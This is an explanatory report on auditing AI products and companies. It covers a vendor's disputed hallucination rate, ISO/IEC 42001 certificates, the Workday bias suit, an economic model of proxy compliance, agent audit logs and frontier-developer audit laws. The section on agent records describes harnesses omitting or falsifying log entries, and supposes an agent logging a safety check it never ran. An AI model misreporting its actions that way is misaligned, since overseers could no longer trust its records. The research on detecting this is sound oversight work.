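The highest rate is 60,000 times the lowest. If the vendor counted errors per word, it could truthfully advertise a severe error rate below 1 in 100,000, even though about one summary in 417 contains a dangerous mistake. Over 5.4 million summaries, that would be about 13,000 dangerous mistakes, compared with 54 if the rate were 1 per 100,000 summaries. Nothing suggests that Pieces counted words, but the figure alone doesn't rule it out.

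Such a low rate is also hard to prove. Even if reviewers found no severe errors, they would have to check about 300,000 summaries to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. At five minutes per summary, this would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one clinician. Software could check more summaries, but somebody would have to measure how many errors it misses.

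### What the settlement required

Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced the settlement with Pieces in September 2024. He said the company's metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety, which could violate the state's consumer protection law. Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also said Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement. Because of the settlement, no court ruled on the dispute.

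The agreement runs for five years, although Pieces said the state could end it after one year on request. When Pieces advertises a metric, it must clearly disclose what the metric means or have an auditor substantiate it. According to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement*, Pieces must also make sure hospital staff know how far to rely on the product. Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024) notes that the law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but the settlement imposed none.

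Letting Pieces choose between publishing a definition of its rate and having the rate audited is a weakness. With a published definition, a hospital can see what the rate counts and try to reproduce it, but nobody has to confirm that Pieces counted correctly. An auditor could confirm the count, but a hospital would still struggle to use the rate without knowing what it measures. Requiring both would have made the claim auditable and ensured that somebody audited it.

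The hospitals had both the summaries and the records, so they could have done some checking themselves. A sample of 500 summaries is far too small to confirm a rate of 1 in 100,000, but if 6% of the summaries contained a false statement, reviewers would expect to find about 30 in the sample.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A vendor can also point to certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for an organisation's AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines by which it develops or uses AI. According to IEC (2023), which co-publishes the standard, it covers how an organisation establishes, implements, maintains and continually improves such a system. The standard sets no maximum error rate or minimum impact ratio, so a company can meet it by identifying and managing its risks and still sell a product that makes more mistakes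 than a buyer would accept.

AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* contrasts the standard's focus on an organisation's practices with the EU's AI Act, which targets individual AI systems. In Mökander, Schuett and colleagues' terms, the certificate comes from a governance audit, not a model or application audit.

ISO publishes the standard, but separate certification bodies assess companies. According to AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs*, the American firm Schellman certified Amazon's cloud business, and a national accreditation board, ANAB, accredits Schellman. NSAI, Ireland's national standards body, assesses companies in two stages, starting with their documents, the scope of the system and management's commitment to it. Because the company hires its certifier, the assessment is a second-party audit.

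Certifiers have had their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, since 2025. BSI, the British standards body, says the standard protects against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI also sells certification, so it has an interest in keeping such competitors out.

The certificate a buyer sees states its scope. Sensiba's *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope* gives sample wording that defines the scope as the management system governing a company's role as an AI provider. AWS's certificate lists the services it covers, so a buyer can check whether it includes the product on offer. AWS also warns customers that its certificate does not certify them. A hospital or employer that buys software from a certified company still has to manage how it uses that software.

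### Workday's certificate

Workday (2025) announced in June that Schellman had certified its AI governance programme to ISO/IEC 42001. Coalfire, another assessor, had attested that the programme followed a voluntary risk framework from the US government. Workday said this step "directly addresses any concerns" about how it identifies and reduces AI risks to human rights and safety. In the same announcement, the head of Schellman's ISO practice described the firm as Workday's "trusted partner" and said that Workday "continues to set the standard for responsible AI". Such praise in a client's press release makes it harder to regard a certifier as independent.

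Workday wrote on its blog that the evaluations validated its commitment to responsible AI, "including fairness testing". The same post describes the ISO certificate as covering the "overall Responsible AI governance program", which includes no finding about how the hiring tools treat older applicants or women. A customer could easily misread the post as saying that outsiders had found the tools fair.

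### The discrimination suit

Four weeks before that announcement, a federal court in San Francisco allowed an age discrimination claim against Workday to proceed for applicants across the country. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, had sued in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and every employer turned him down, sometimes within hours. He and the other plaintiffs now allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that the court rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate, but is letting the plaintiffs argue that the tools put protected groups at a disadvantage.

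The suit concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. Spotlight also measures how well an application fits the job, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters. Each employer decides whether to switch the features on.

*The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) explains how the court separated Workday's responsibility from the employer's. The maker of a spreadsheet isn't responsible if an employer uses it to filter out everyone over 40. Workday may be responsible because its AI allegedly rejects or recommends candidates itself. But when an employer screens people only by its own criteria, Workday is in the same position as the spreadsheet maker.

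The court has not decided whether the tools discriminate. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked it to let them sue as a class. On 10 November, Workday opposed this and asked the court to break up the group suing over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that, for most of these people, there is no evidence its AI scored them. The court is due to hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

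Workday also argues that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features make no difference, because most applications fail with or without AI. In 2024, people sent more than 356 million applications through Workday and employers made about 27 million offers, roughly one for every 13 applications. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants fail at employers that had switched on a challenged feature and at those that had not, but Workday says the data the plaintiffs have obtained contains no ages.

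### What the court has made public

Workday tested Candidate Skills Match for bias, and the plaintiffs asked for the data, the code and the results. In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, protected all three. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* reports that she ruled this way because Workday's lawyers had chosen the data, the purpose was legal advice, and the company had not given the data to a regulator. Favro's *AI Governance* notes that she accepted that the tests had "probative value" for the case.

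The plaintiffs objected that Workday advertised its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet". Beeler held that Workday did not lose the privilege merely by mentioning the tests outside court, and the district judge upheld the decision in June. A vendor can therefore tell customers that it tests for bias and still withhold the results from people who say bias harmed them. The law firm Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* warns that a vendor would risk losing the privilege if it relied on good results to defend itself in court.

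Workday told the court that only people who needed the tests for legal advice could see them. If that is true, Schellman's auditors probably did not see those tests, though Workday may have shown them others.

The plaintiffs also failed to get applicant records from Workday, because under its contracts each employer owns its own data. In July the court added that Workday did not possess the data, which is stored in password-protected accounts that Workday may not freely enter. Some of the employers the plaintiffs had approached told them to ask Workday.

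| Question | Certificate | Court case so far |
|---|---|---|
| Does Workday have a system for managing AI risks? | Yes, according to Schellman | Not at issue |
| Did it test Candidate Skills Match for bias? | Not stated | Yes |
| What were the results? | Not stated | Privileged |
| Which employers switched the features on? | Not stated | The court told the parties to plan how Workday would produce a list |
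| Do the tools disadvantage older applicants? | Not stated | Undecided |
| How diverse is Workday's own workforce? | Not stated | Workday must give its official filings to the plaintiffs |

Beeler ordered the workforce filings because Workday uses the same tools in its own hiring. A lawsuit can reveal facts that a vendor would not volunteer, but after almost four years this one still has not produced the most important comparison.

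### A model of visible compliance

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) offers an economic explanation of why a vendor might produce documents and certificates but do too little to reduce actual harm. In the model, a vendor decides how much evidence to make available and how much to reduce the risk of harm. A buyer then decides whether to buy and how closely to monitor the product.

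| Symbol | Meaning | Value in their example |
|---|---|---|
| *t* | Auditability: how far the vendor lets others check the product | 0.2, the minimum that buyers accept |
| *m* | The buyer's monitoring after the purchase | The buyer chooses |
| *e* | Mitigation: how much the vendor reduces the probability of harm | The vendor chooses |
| θ | Probability of harm without mitigation | 0.6 |
| α, β | How strongly auditability and monitoring produce evidence | 1 each |
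| κ | The buyer's loss if harm occurs | 1 |
| δ | Share of the loss that evidence lets the buyer recover if switching is free | 1 |
| *s* | Cost of switching to another vendor | 9 or 1 |
| λ*F* | Scale of the penalty when there is evidence | 1 |
| Δ | The vendor's exposure to independent audits | 0 or 1 |
| *k*ₘ, *k*ₑ | How steeply the costs of monitoring and mitigation rise | 1 each |

The detection probability is the chance that the vendor's openness and the buyer's monitoring produce evidence that somebody can act on:

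*p*(*t*, *m*) = 1 − exp(−α*t* − β*m*)

With *t* at 0.2 and no monitoring, *p* is about 18%. If the buyer raises *m* to 0.1, it increases to 26%.

Monitoring benefits the buyer only through what it can recover with the evidence, and it can recover the share δ / (1 + *s*). With a switching cost of 1, this is half of the loss, and with a switching cost of 9 it is a tenth. The buyer increases monitoring until a little more would cost as much as it brings in:

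*k*ₘ*m* = κ(θ − *e*) × δ / (1 + *s*) × β exp(−α*t* − β*m*)

A higher *s* makes the right-hand side smaller, so the buyer monitors less. For example, a hospital that has built a vendor's tool into all its record systems can't credibly threaten to leave, so it gains less from proving a fault.

The vendor stops at the minimum auditability because going further costs money, wins no extra sales and makes a penalty more likely. If some risk remains, it chooses this much mitigation:

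*e* = (λ*F* / *k*ₑ) × (*H* + Δ), where *H* = *p* + (1 − *p*) × β*m* / (1 + β*m*)

The second part of *H* reflects the buyer's reaction. When the vendor makes the product safer, the buyer monitors less, which further lowers the penalty the vendor can expect. Burnat and Davidson call the result "proxy compliance" if the vendor meets the visible minimum but reduces harm less than would be best for society. In their example, removing the whole risk would be best.

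### Comparing the four remedies

- **Independent audit rights** increase Δ, because auditors can find evidence without the vendor's permission.
- **Portability** lowers *s* by letting buyers take their data and settings to a competitor.
- **Incident reporting** adds an exposure μρ, where ρ is the probability that a reportable incident reaches the regulator in usable form and μ is the scale of the penalty.
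- **Liability for outcomes** adds an exposure λ_O*F*_O, which the vendor faces when harm occurs, however little of the usual evidence there is.

The table includes the three cases that Burnat and Davidson worked out and two more that follow from their equations, free switching and audits alone:

| Case | *s* | Δ | Monitoring | Mitigation | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked in, no audits | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 37% |
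| Easier switching | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 27% |
| Free switching | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 21% |
| Locked in, with audits | 9 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.60 | 0% |
| Easier switching and audits | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0% |

Burnat and Davidson call audit rights the strongest single remedy. In this example they work better than portability, since even free switching leaves a 21% chance of harm. But incident reporting and liability affect the vendor's calculation in the same way as audits, so an extra exposure of 0.42 from either would also bring the probability of harm to zero. The equations alone don't determine which of these three remedies is strongest, because that depends on how much exposure each creates in practice.

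All three could fall short. An auditor who depends on the vendor's goodwill adds little to Δ, and the EU's self-assessments mostly affect *t*. Incident reports miss harm that nobody notices, such as an unfair rejection that looks like any other. Liability usually requires proof of what caused the harm. Burnat and Davidson note that the EU's revised product liability law covers software, but claimants must still prove a defect, damage and causation. In the Workday case, the company says the plaintiffs' own expert declined to give an opinion on causation.

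### Assumptions and possible tests

The vendor does only the minimum because buyers in the model ask only whether the product meets it. If some hospitals paid more for a tool they could check properly, a vendor might exceed the minimum. The model also covers a single vendor and a single sale, so the vendor has no later sales to lose from a bad reputation.

Its buyers can see how much the vendor has reduced the risk, but this doesn't affect whether they buy. Real hospitals care about errors in summaries but can't see the error rate before they sign.

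In the model, monitoring produces evidence but doesn't prevent harm. In practice, a doctor who checks a summary against the record may catch a mistake before it reaches the patient. Lock-in could encourage this kind of checking rather than discourage it, because a hospital that can't replace a poor tool has more reason to watch it closely.

Burnat and Davidson present their numbers as an illustration and propose ways to test the mechanism. Researchers could compare similar sectors that introduced purchasing requirements at different times, or measure whether buyers monitor more after a rule makes switching easier. They could also track the gap between vendors' reported performance and independent results when auditors gain access. Simple comparisons between sectors would mislead, because risky sectors may have both more audits and more harm.

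For hospital software, the most direct test of the central claim about lock-in would be to record how many summaries each hospital checks, how often it obtains corrections, and what it would cost to change vendors. If locked-in hospitals checked as many summaries and obtained corrections as often as other hospitals, the claim would be wrong, at least for that market.

### Audit rights in purchasing contracts

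The best time for a buyer to demand the right to audit is before it signs, when it has the most bargaining power. A hospital's contract could define a severe error, cap the rate at one per 1,000 summaries, and let the hospital draw 1,000 summaries at random each year for clinicians to check. Suppose the tool fails the audit if they find four or more severe errors. A tool that averages one per 1,000 would fail by chance about 2% of the time, while one that averages six would fail about 85% of the time. The tool in the earlier example, with 2.4 per 1,000, would fail only 22% of the time, so catching it reliably would take a larger sample. At five minutes per summary, checking 1,000 takes about 83 hours.

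This right is useful only if the hospital exercises it. In the model, auditability produces some evidence even if the buyer does no monitoring, but an actual audit clause produces none unless someone invokes it.

Employers own their applicants' data, so if they record sex and age, they can calculate selection rates by sex and age without the vendor's help. Strydom says employers should be able to show which AI features they switched on, what criteria they set and why, and warns that the software may change after they configure it. A contract should therefore require notice of new versions, so the buyer knows when an old test no longer applies.

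The contract should also specify who may see the results. If confidentiality clauses stop four hospitals from sharing their findings, each may find the same fault and assume it is an isolated mistake.

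## Records that show what an AI agent did

When an AI agent sends an email or changes a file, the only record of what happened may be the one that the agent's own software wrote. By contrast, a hospital that doubts a vendor's summaries can compare them with its own patient records.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as software that repeatedly consults a large language model and uses tools until it reaches a stopping point. In each round, the software gives the model instructions and the information gathered so far. The model picks a tool, such as a file search or an email program, and the software runs the tool and returns the result to the model. Engineers call this software the harness, and it usually also writes the log.

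A fault in the harness can therefore affect both what the agent does and what the log contains. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks that accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent three calls in one reply, SWE-agent refused the reply, asked for a single call, and left both the reply and the refusal out of the saved record. Everything in the record was true, but a reader could not tell from it that anything was missing. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records were missing replies, for this reason or one other.

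Many agents also record their own approvals. If the log contains "user confirmed", an auditor has only the harness's word that anybody did.

### One firm's emails in March

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the problem with a teaching example. They invented the records and ran no agent. In the example, a firm has an agent that reads one case folder, summarises it and emails documents. The firm says that "a person approves every external email", but doesn't define approval or say which period the claim covers.

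The rewritten claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. The policy requires a signed-in person to approve a grant naming the recipient and the attachment before the agent sends the email. A grant is a permission that an authorization server, separate from the agent, issues. It identifies the attachment by its hash, a short code computed from its contents that changes if anyone alters the file.

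This claim is narrower than the firm's statement because it excludes emails without attachments and allows a person to approve several documents for one recipient at once. Even if the auditor found the claim supported, the firm could not go back to saying "every external email".

Three records bear on the claim:

| Record | Writer | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Agent log | The agent | The emails it reports sending, with recipient, attachment hash and any grant it relied on |
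| Grant log | The authorization server; the identity team exports it | Who approved which recipient and attachment, and when |
| Delivery log | The mail gateway, which every external email must pass; the IT team exports it | Each delivery, with a hash that the gateway computed itself |

Zhao and colleagues then take the claim through five states of evidence:

| State | What the auditor has | Verdict | Reason |
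|---|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's settings, which let it email any domain and include an approval step | March claim undecidable | Settings show what the agent could do, not what it sent |
| B | Email tx-19: the three logs agree, and the server logged a person's approval four seconds before delivery | This email complied | Three separately written records match, but the other emails still need checking |
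| C | Email tx-23, to a press address: a confirmation in the agent's chat window, a delivery, and no grant in a complete server log | March claim contradicted | A confirmation is not a grant, and one violation is enough |
| D | Email tx-31: the agent log names no grant, and the server has lost its log for that hour | Undecidable for this email | The missing grant may have existed |
| E | A validly signed agent log with three emails, while the gateway shows four from the agent's account; the server holds no grant for the fourth | Undecidable for the fourth email | A person may have used the same account |

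The user in State C may well have wanted to send the email. The verdict means only that the firm did not follow P-7, and even that depends on the server log being complete.

States C and E also show that a less complete log can help the firm. The auditor knows that the agent sent tx-23 because the agent logged it. If the agent had left it out, the auditor could not have ruled out that a colleague sent it from the shared account, and the claim would have stayed undecidable. The firm could prevent this by having the gateway record which program sent each email.

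The three records have different writers, all from the same firm. This separation may satisfy the firm's directors, who want to know whether the agent's team is telling them the truth. A client who distrusts the whole firm would want at least one record that the firm cannot change, such as the recipient's copy of the email.

### Three conditions for supporting a claim

Zhao and colleagues prove that evidence can support a claim like this only if it meets three conditions. They assume that the agent and its team may leave actions out of their log but never invent any, and that independent writers accurately record what passes through them. Each proof describes two possible histories that leave the same records, although the claim is true in one and false in the other, as with the lender's 200 missing applications.

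The auditor needs evidence that covers every action and is independent of the agent. Suppose the agent's log lists two emails sent in March, each with a valid grant. The log would be the same if the agent had also sent a third email without a grant and left it out, so it cannot show that every email had a grant. The gateway's log would include the third email, but only if the agent had no way to send it except through the gateway. An agent that can open a web browser might send it from a webmail account instead, and the gateway would not record it.

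Authorisation must be tied to the details of each action. If a grant permitted the agent to "send email" without further detail, the server's log would be the same whether the user had approved sending a contract to the firm's lawyer or to a journalist. The same problem arises if only the agent recorded the approval, since its log could show a confirmation that nobody gave. The independent record must therefore include whatever determines the action's effect, which for P-7 is the recipient and the attachment.

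Finally, the auditor must check completeness separately from integrity, because proof that nobody altered the log is not proof that it contains everything.

Even meeting all three conditions does not guarantee support, since a single unmonitored route can hide a violation.

Assuming that agents never invent actions simplifies the proofs but is unsafe in practice. Few agents would invent a violation, but one might well log a safety check it never ran. Auditors can catch this by also tracing log entries back to the events, as they would with a ledger.

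### What hash chains and signatures prove

A hash function turns any text into a short string, and changing one letter of the text produces a different string. In a hash chain, each new hash also covers the previous one:

*h*₁ = H(entry 1)
*h*₂ = H(*h*₁, entry 2)
*h*₃ = H(*h*₂, entry 3)

If someone later edits entry 1, the recomputed values of *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₃ will no longer match the stored ones, so the edit is easy to detect. A digital signature adds evidence of who wrote the log. The writer signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature.

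However, a writer that holds both the log and the private key can edit entry 1, recalculate the chain and sign it again. To detect this, somebody else has to keep a checkpoint, such as a dated copy of *h*₃, which the rewritten chain would not match. This makes the log tamper-evident, meaning that changes can be detected but not prevented. The term "tamper-proof", which some vendors use, overstates this protection.

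None of these measures can detect an event that was never logged. In State E, the agent could have chained and signed its three entries correctly and deposited *h*₃ with an outsider the same day. Every check would pass even though the fourth email was missing from the log.

Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs. A second log, kept outside the harness, exposed all 28 falsehoods.

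### What existing agent software records

The same researchers had a language model examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks, the software packages companies use to build agents. The model had to quote the file and line for each verdict. It found no framework that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework itself. Thirteen keep nothing of the kind, and the other three write their own logs, to which they can only add entries. A model from a second vendor agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and also found no framework that passed.

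The audit covered published code, not companies' live systems. A company that wants a gateway would have to add it itself, as the firm in the example did.

Careful reading cannot make up for a missing second record. Dai and colleagues took 115 logs and changed one thing in each by removing, rewriting or inventing an entry. They kept the changes subtle enough that a strong model, shown both versions side by side, could not reliably pick the altered one. Then they asked AI models and 20 volunteers to judge the logs one at a time:

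| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Unaltered logs called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three volunteers | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also wrongly flagged two in five unaltered logs. The same three models used the logs to identify the software fault the agent had been dealing with in 74% to 91% of runs. So the logs are useful to a developer who trusts them and wants to fix a bug, but much less useful to someone who suspects they are false.

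A second log gave far better results. One recorder, between the harness and the model, copied every request and reply. Another, in the computer environment, noted every program started and every file changed. Scripts checked these records against the harness's log, and the log against the records. In a test on 84 new runs, with the rules fixed beforehand, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. It raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered logs, although it found SWE-agent's lost replies in 15 of them.

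On an earlier set of logs, the scripts found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs. Most of these false alarms occurred because the harness never sends the last tool result of a run back to the model, which is harmless. After reading the logs, the researchers wrote more exceptions into the scripts, which reduced the false alarms to one. A company that adopts this method should expect similar work for each new log format.

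The two recorders also detect different kinds of falsification. In 14 runs, the researchers arranged for any failed software test to be changed to a pass before the result reached the model or the log. The recorder of model traffic copied the false result. The other recorder had stored the test program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test failed.

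Whoever runs the second log could falsify it too, so Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs. Every copy matched the second log exactly. A client could ask for the same comparison if the provider keeps copies and the firm agrees to release them.

These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes in an environment the researchers controlled. An agent that works for days with email, payments and other companies' systems acts through many more routes that would need recording, and the provider's copies would cover only the agent's exchanges with the model.

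### How far the 2026 drafts go

Several bodies are drafting standards for agents, and none of the drafts creates a legal duty. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at the earliest stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how agents can log their actions in a "tamper-proof and verifiable manner" and how to tie those actions to a person's authorisation, but they set no requirements. NIST has since published a summary of the comments it received and is still collecting feedback (*Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*).

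Zhao and colleagues point out that a separate NIST draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), covers only datasets and models. An approval step is part of the system around the model, so the templates have no field for it.

Kasselman and colleagues' draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, is strongest on authorisation. Under the draft, a confirmation in the agent's own window is not enough by itself, and the agent must tie it to a grant from the authorization server. The distinction between a confirmation and a grant decided State C. But the seven items that every log must include cover the requested action and not its recipient or attachment. A firm could therefore log everything the draft requires and still be unable to show what the person had approved.

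The draft also requires tamper-evident logs and recommends comparing events across agents, tools and models, but it leaves each organisation to write its own policy and compliance criteria. An IETF working group adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version in September 2026. According to Zhao and colleagues, that version still does not include the recipient among the required items.

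*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced a list of the main security risks for agents from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance. Zhao and colleagues report that the list advises logging details such as the recipient. OWASP has also taken over the *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, a specification for controlling agents at runtime. In version 0.1.0, a separate program called the Guardian can allow, refuse or change an agent's action.

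| Condition | IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues | *Agent Control Standard*, version 0.1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent record of every action | Recommends comparing events across components | A separate Guardian, which depends on the agent's software to report each action |
| Authorisation tied to details | Requires a grant, but not a log of the recipient | The Guardian can ask for approval; a hash of each request's content is required only in an optional profile |
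| Completeness checked apart from integrity | Requires tamper-evident logs; no completeness test | Requires a hash chain; no completeness test |

Both documents require protection for log entries, but neither requires anyone to compare the log with a second record. Tamper evidence is easier to write into a standard because it works the same way for every agent. A suitable second record depends on the action, such as a mail gateway's log for an email or a bank statement for a payment.

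Individuals have also submitted proposals to the IETF. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) defines a log format with a hash chain and optional signatures, which would do nothing about State E. *SCITT AI Agent Execution* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes evidence records held by an independent party, because operators can alter the logs they control. This would prevent later rewriting, but it would expose omissions only if the independent party learned of events from someone other than the agent. *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026) is meant to stop the audited party from forging its own trail, but the log covers the creation and revocation of agents' identities, not the emails they send. An IETF draft on audit architecture comes closer to what Zhao and colleagues want, because it has several parties generate records, and it links a user's intent and authorisation to the agent's actions.

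### What complete records leave open

Even perfect records would not show what the approver understood. For tx-19, the server's log establishes that whoever was signed in to a certain account approved this recipient and this file, but not whether they read the attachment carefully or even opened it. The example includes the time of approval but not the time of the request. If the server logged both, an auditor could at least notice when someone approved a 40-page contract within two seconds of the request.

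Asking people to approve every email separately might make this worse, because someone who clicks "yes" all day may stop reading. Zhao and colleagues prefer asking people to approve a clearly defined batch, which an auditor can check just as well.

Rules that need interpretation raise a different problem. Suppose P-7 also banned attachments that disclose identifying information. The hash would prove which file the agent sent, but someone would have to read the file to check for such information, and two readers might disagree about whether a job title and a small town identify a person. The firm could make part of the rule checkable by forbidding any name on its client list, but this would miss people the text identifies in other ways.

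Zhao and colleagues also leave out chains of agents that delegate work to one another. If the firm's agent asked another company's agent to send the email, the two organisations might each hold only some of the records (the grant, the delivery and the two agents' logs).

The second log seems to need a modest amount of storage, at least for short coding tasks. In the last set of runs by Dai and colleagues, it had to be 1.08 times the size of the logs it checked, but was actually 2.78 times their size because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step. The software took about 230 lines of code, plus 15 to 26 lines for each log format. The researchers did not measure what it would cost to route a company's email and payments through systems the agent cannot control, or to have staff investigate each mismatch. Those costs are likely to be much higher.

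A second log also creates a second copy of sensitive information. Dai and colleagues' log contained every message to and from the model, which in a law firm would include clients' documents. Zhao and colleagues recommend keeping only the fields that the decision rule needs and limiting access and retention. For P-7, a log of recipients, attachment hashes, grants, senders and times would be enough, without any text from the emails.

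Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends that customers remove personal data before storing a log, since afterwards every use of the log raises data protection questions. But if the firm removed the recipient's address, nobody could check whether the grant covered that recipient. The firm could instead store a hash of the address, which would let an auditor match the two records without reading the address. An ordinary hash offers little privacy, because anyone with a list of likely addresses can hash each one and look for a match. A keyed hash, which requires a secret key to compute, would prevent this as long as the people who read the log don't have the key.

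## Outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, test their own models and publish summaries of the results. Outsiders rarely have a second record of what happens inside these companies, whereas a client who doubts a firm's log of its agent's emails can check their own inbox. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year.

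### Scoring the voluntary commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The commitments included letting people inside and outside each company test models for dangers before release, and protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

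In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed rubric for the eight commitments and scored all 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on it, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

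A zero may mean only that a company disclosed nothing, as with the bias audits missing from New York employers' websites. A company with excellent security that never discusses it gets the same score as one with no security. The researchers recommended that companies disclose how they meet each commitment in a form that others can verify.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, documents that set out which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve such frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They measure what the companies wrote, not whether the companies follow it.

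### When a framework becomes binding

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A company that violates its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

SB 53 lets the state enforce the commitments a company makes in its framework, but only if they are specific enough. If a company promises to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons before releasing it, the state can take the company to court for skipping the test. Without the law, the company would mainly risk embarrassment. But if the company only promises to "take biological risks seriously", the state has almost nothing to enforce.

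This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. Publishing the frameworks partly counters that incentive, because researchers can compare them and criticise the weak ones. SB 53 does not require anyone outside a company to check whether the company followed its framework.

### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois added an audit requirement in July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies it to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first meet both conditions, whichever is later.

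The Illinois statute limits the audit to Section 10, which requires developers to publish and follow a framework, publish a report with each new model and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours and the protections for whistleblowers are in other sections, so an auditor could find full compliance at a company that had failed to report an incident, unless the failure also broke the company's framework. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) instead describes the audit as covering the developer's obligations under the whole Act.

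The framework must cover catastrophic risks, in which a model could materially contribute to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Act lists three ways this could happen: a model could give expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape human control. The audit does not cover biased decisions or wrong medical summaries.

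The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of whatever the developer published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking and copying. The Act doesn't specify whether "materials" include the model itself, so an auditor who wants to run new tests or interview engineers may have to negotiate.

The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor must also describe the methods used and the information reviewed, and disclose conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports could appear well after January 2028.

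Developers may redact the report where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The drafters evidently expected officials to obtain unredacted reports occasionally, because they exempted any in the state's possession from public records requests. Still, the attorney general may have to rely on a report the company has redacted when deciding whether to investigate it.

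A bad finding has no automatic consequence either. Only the attorney general can sue, and can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company that has just reached the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

Illinois avoided one weakness of New York City's law on hiring software, which is that outsiders can't tell which employers it covers. From January 2027, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement before they operate in Illinois, and officials will publish a list of those that have filed. Anyone will be able to check which companies on the list have published an audit.

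### Rules for auditors in California and Virginia

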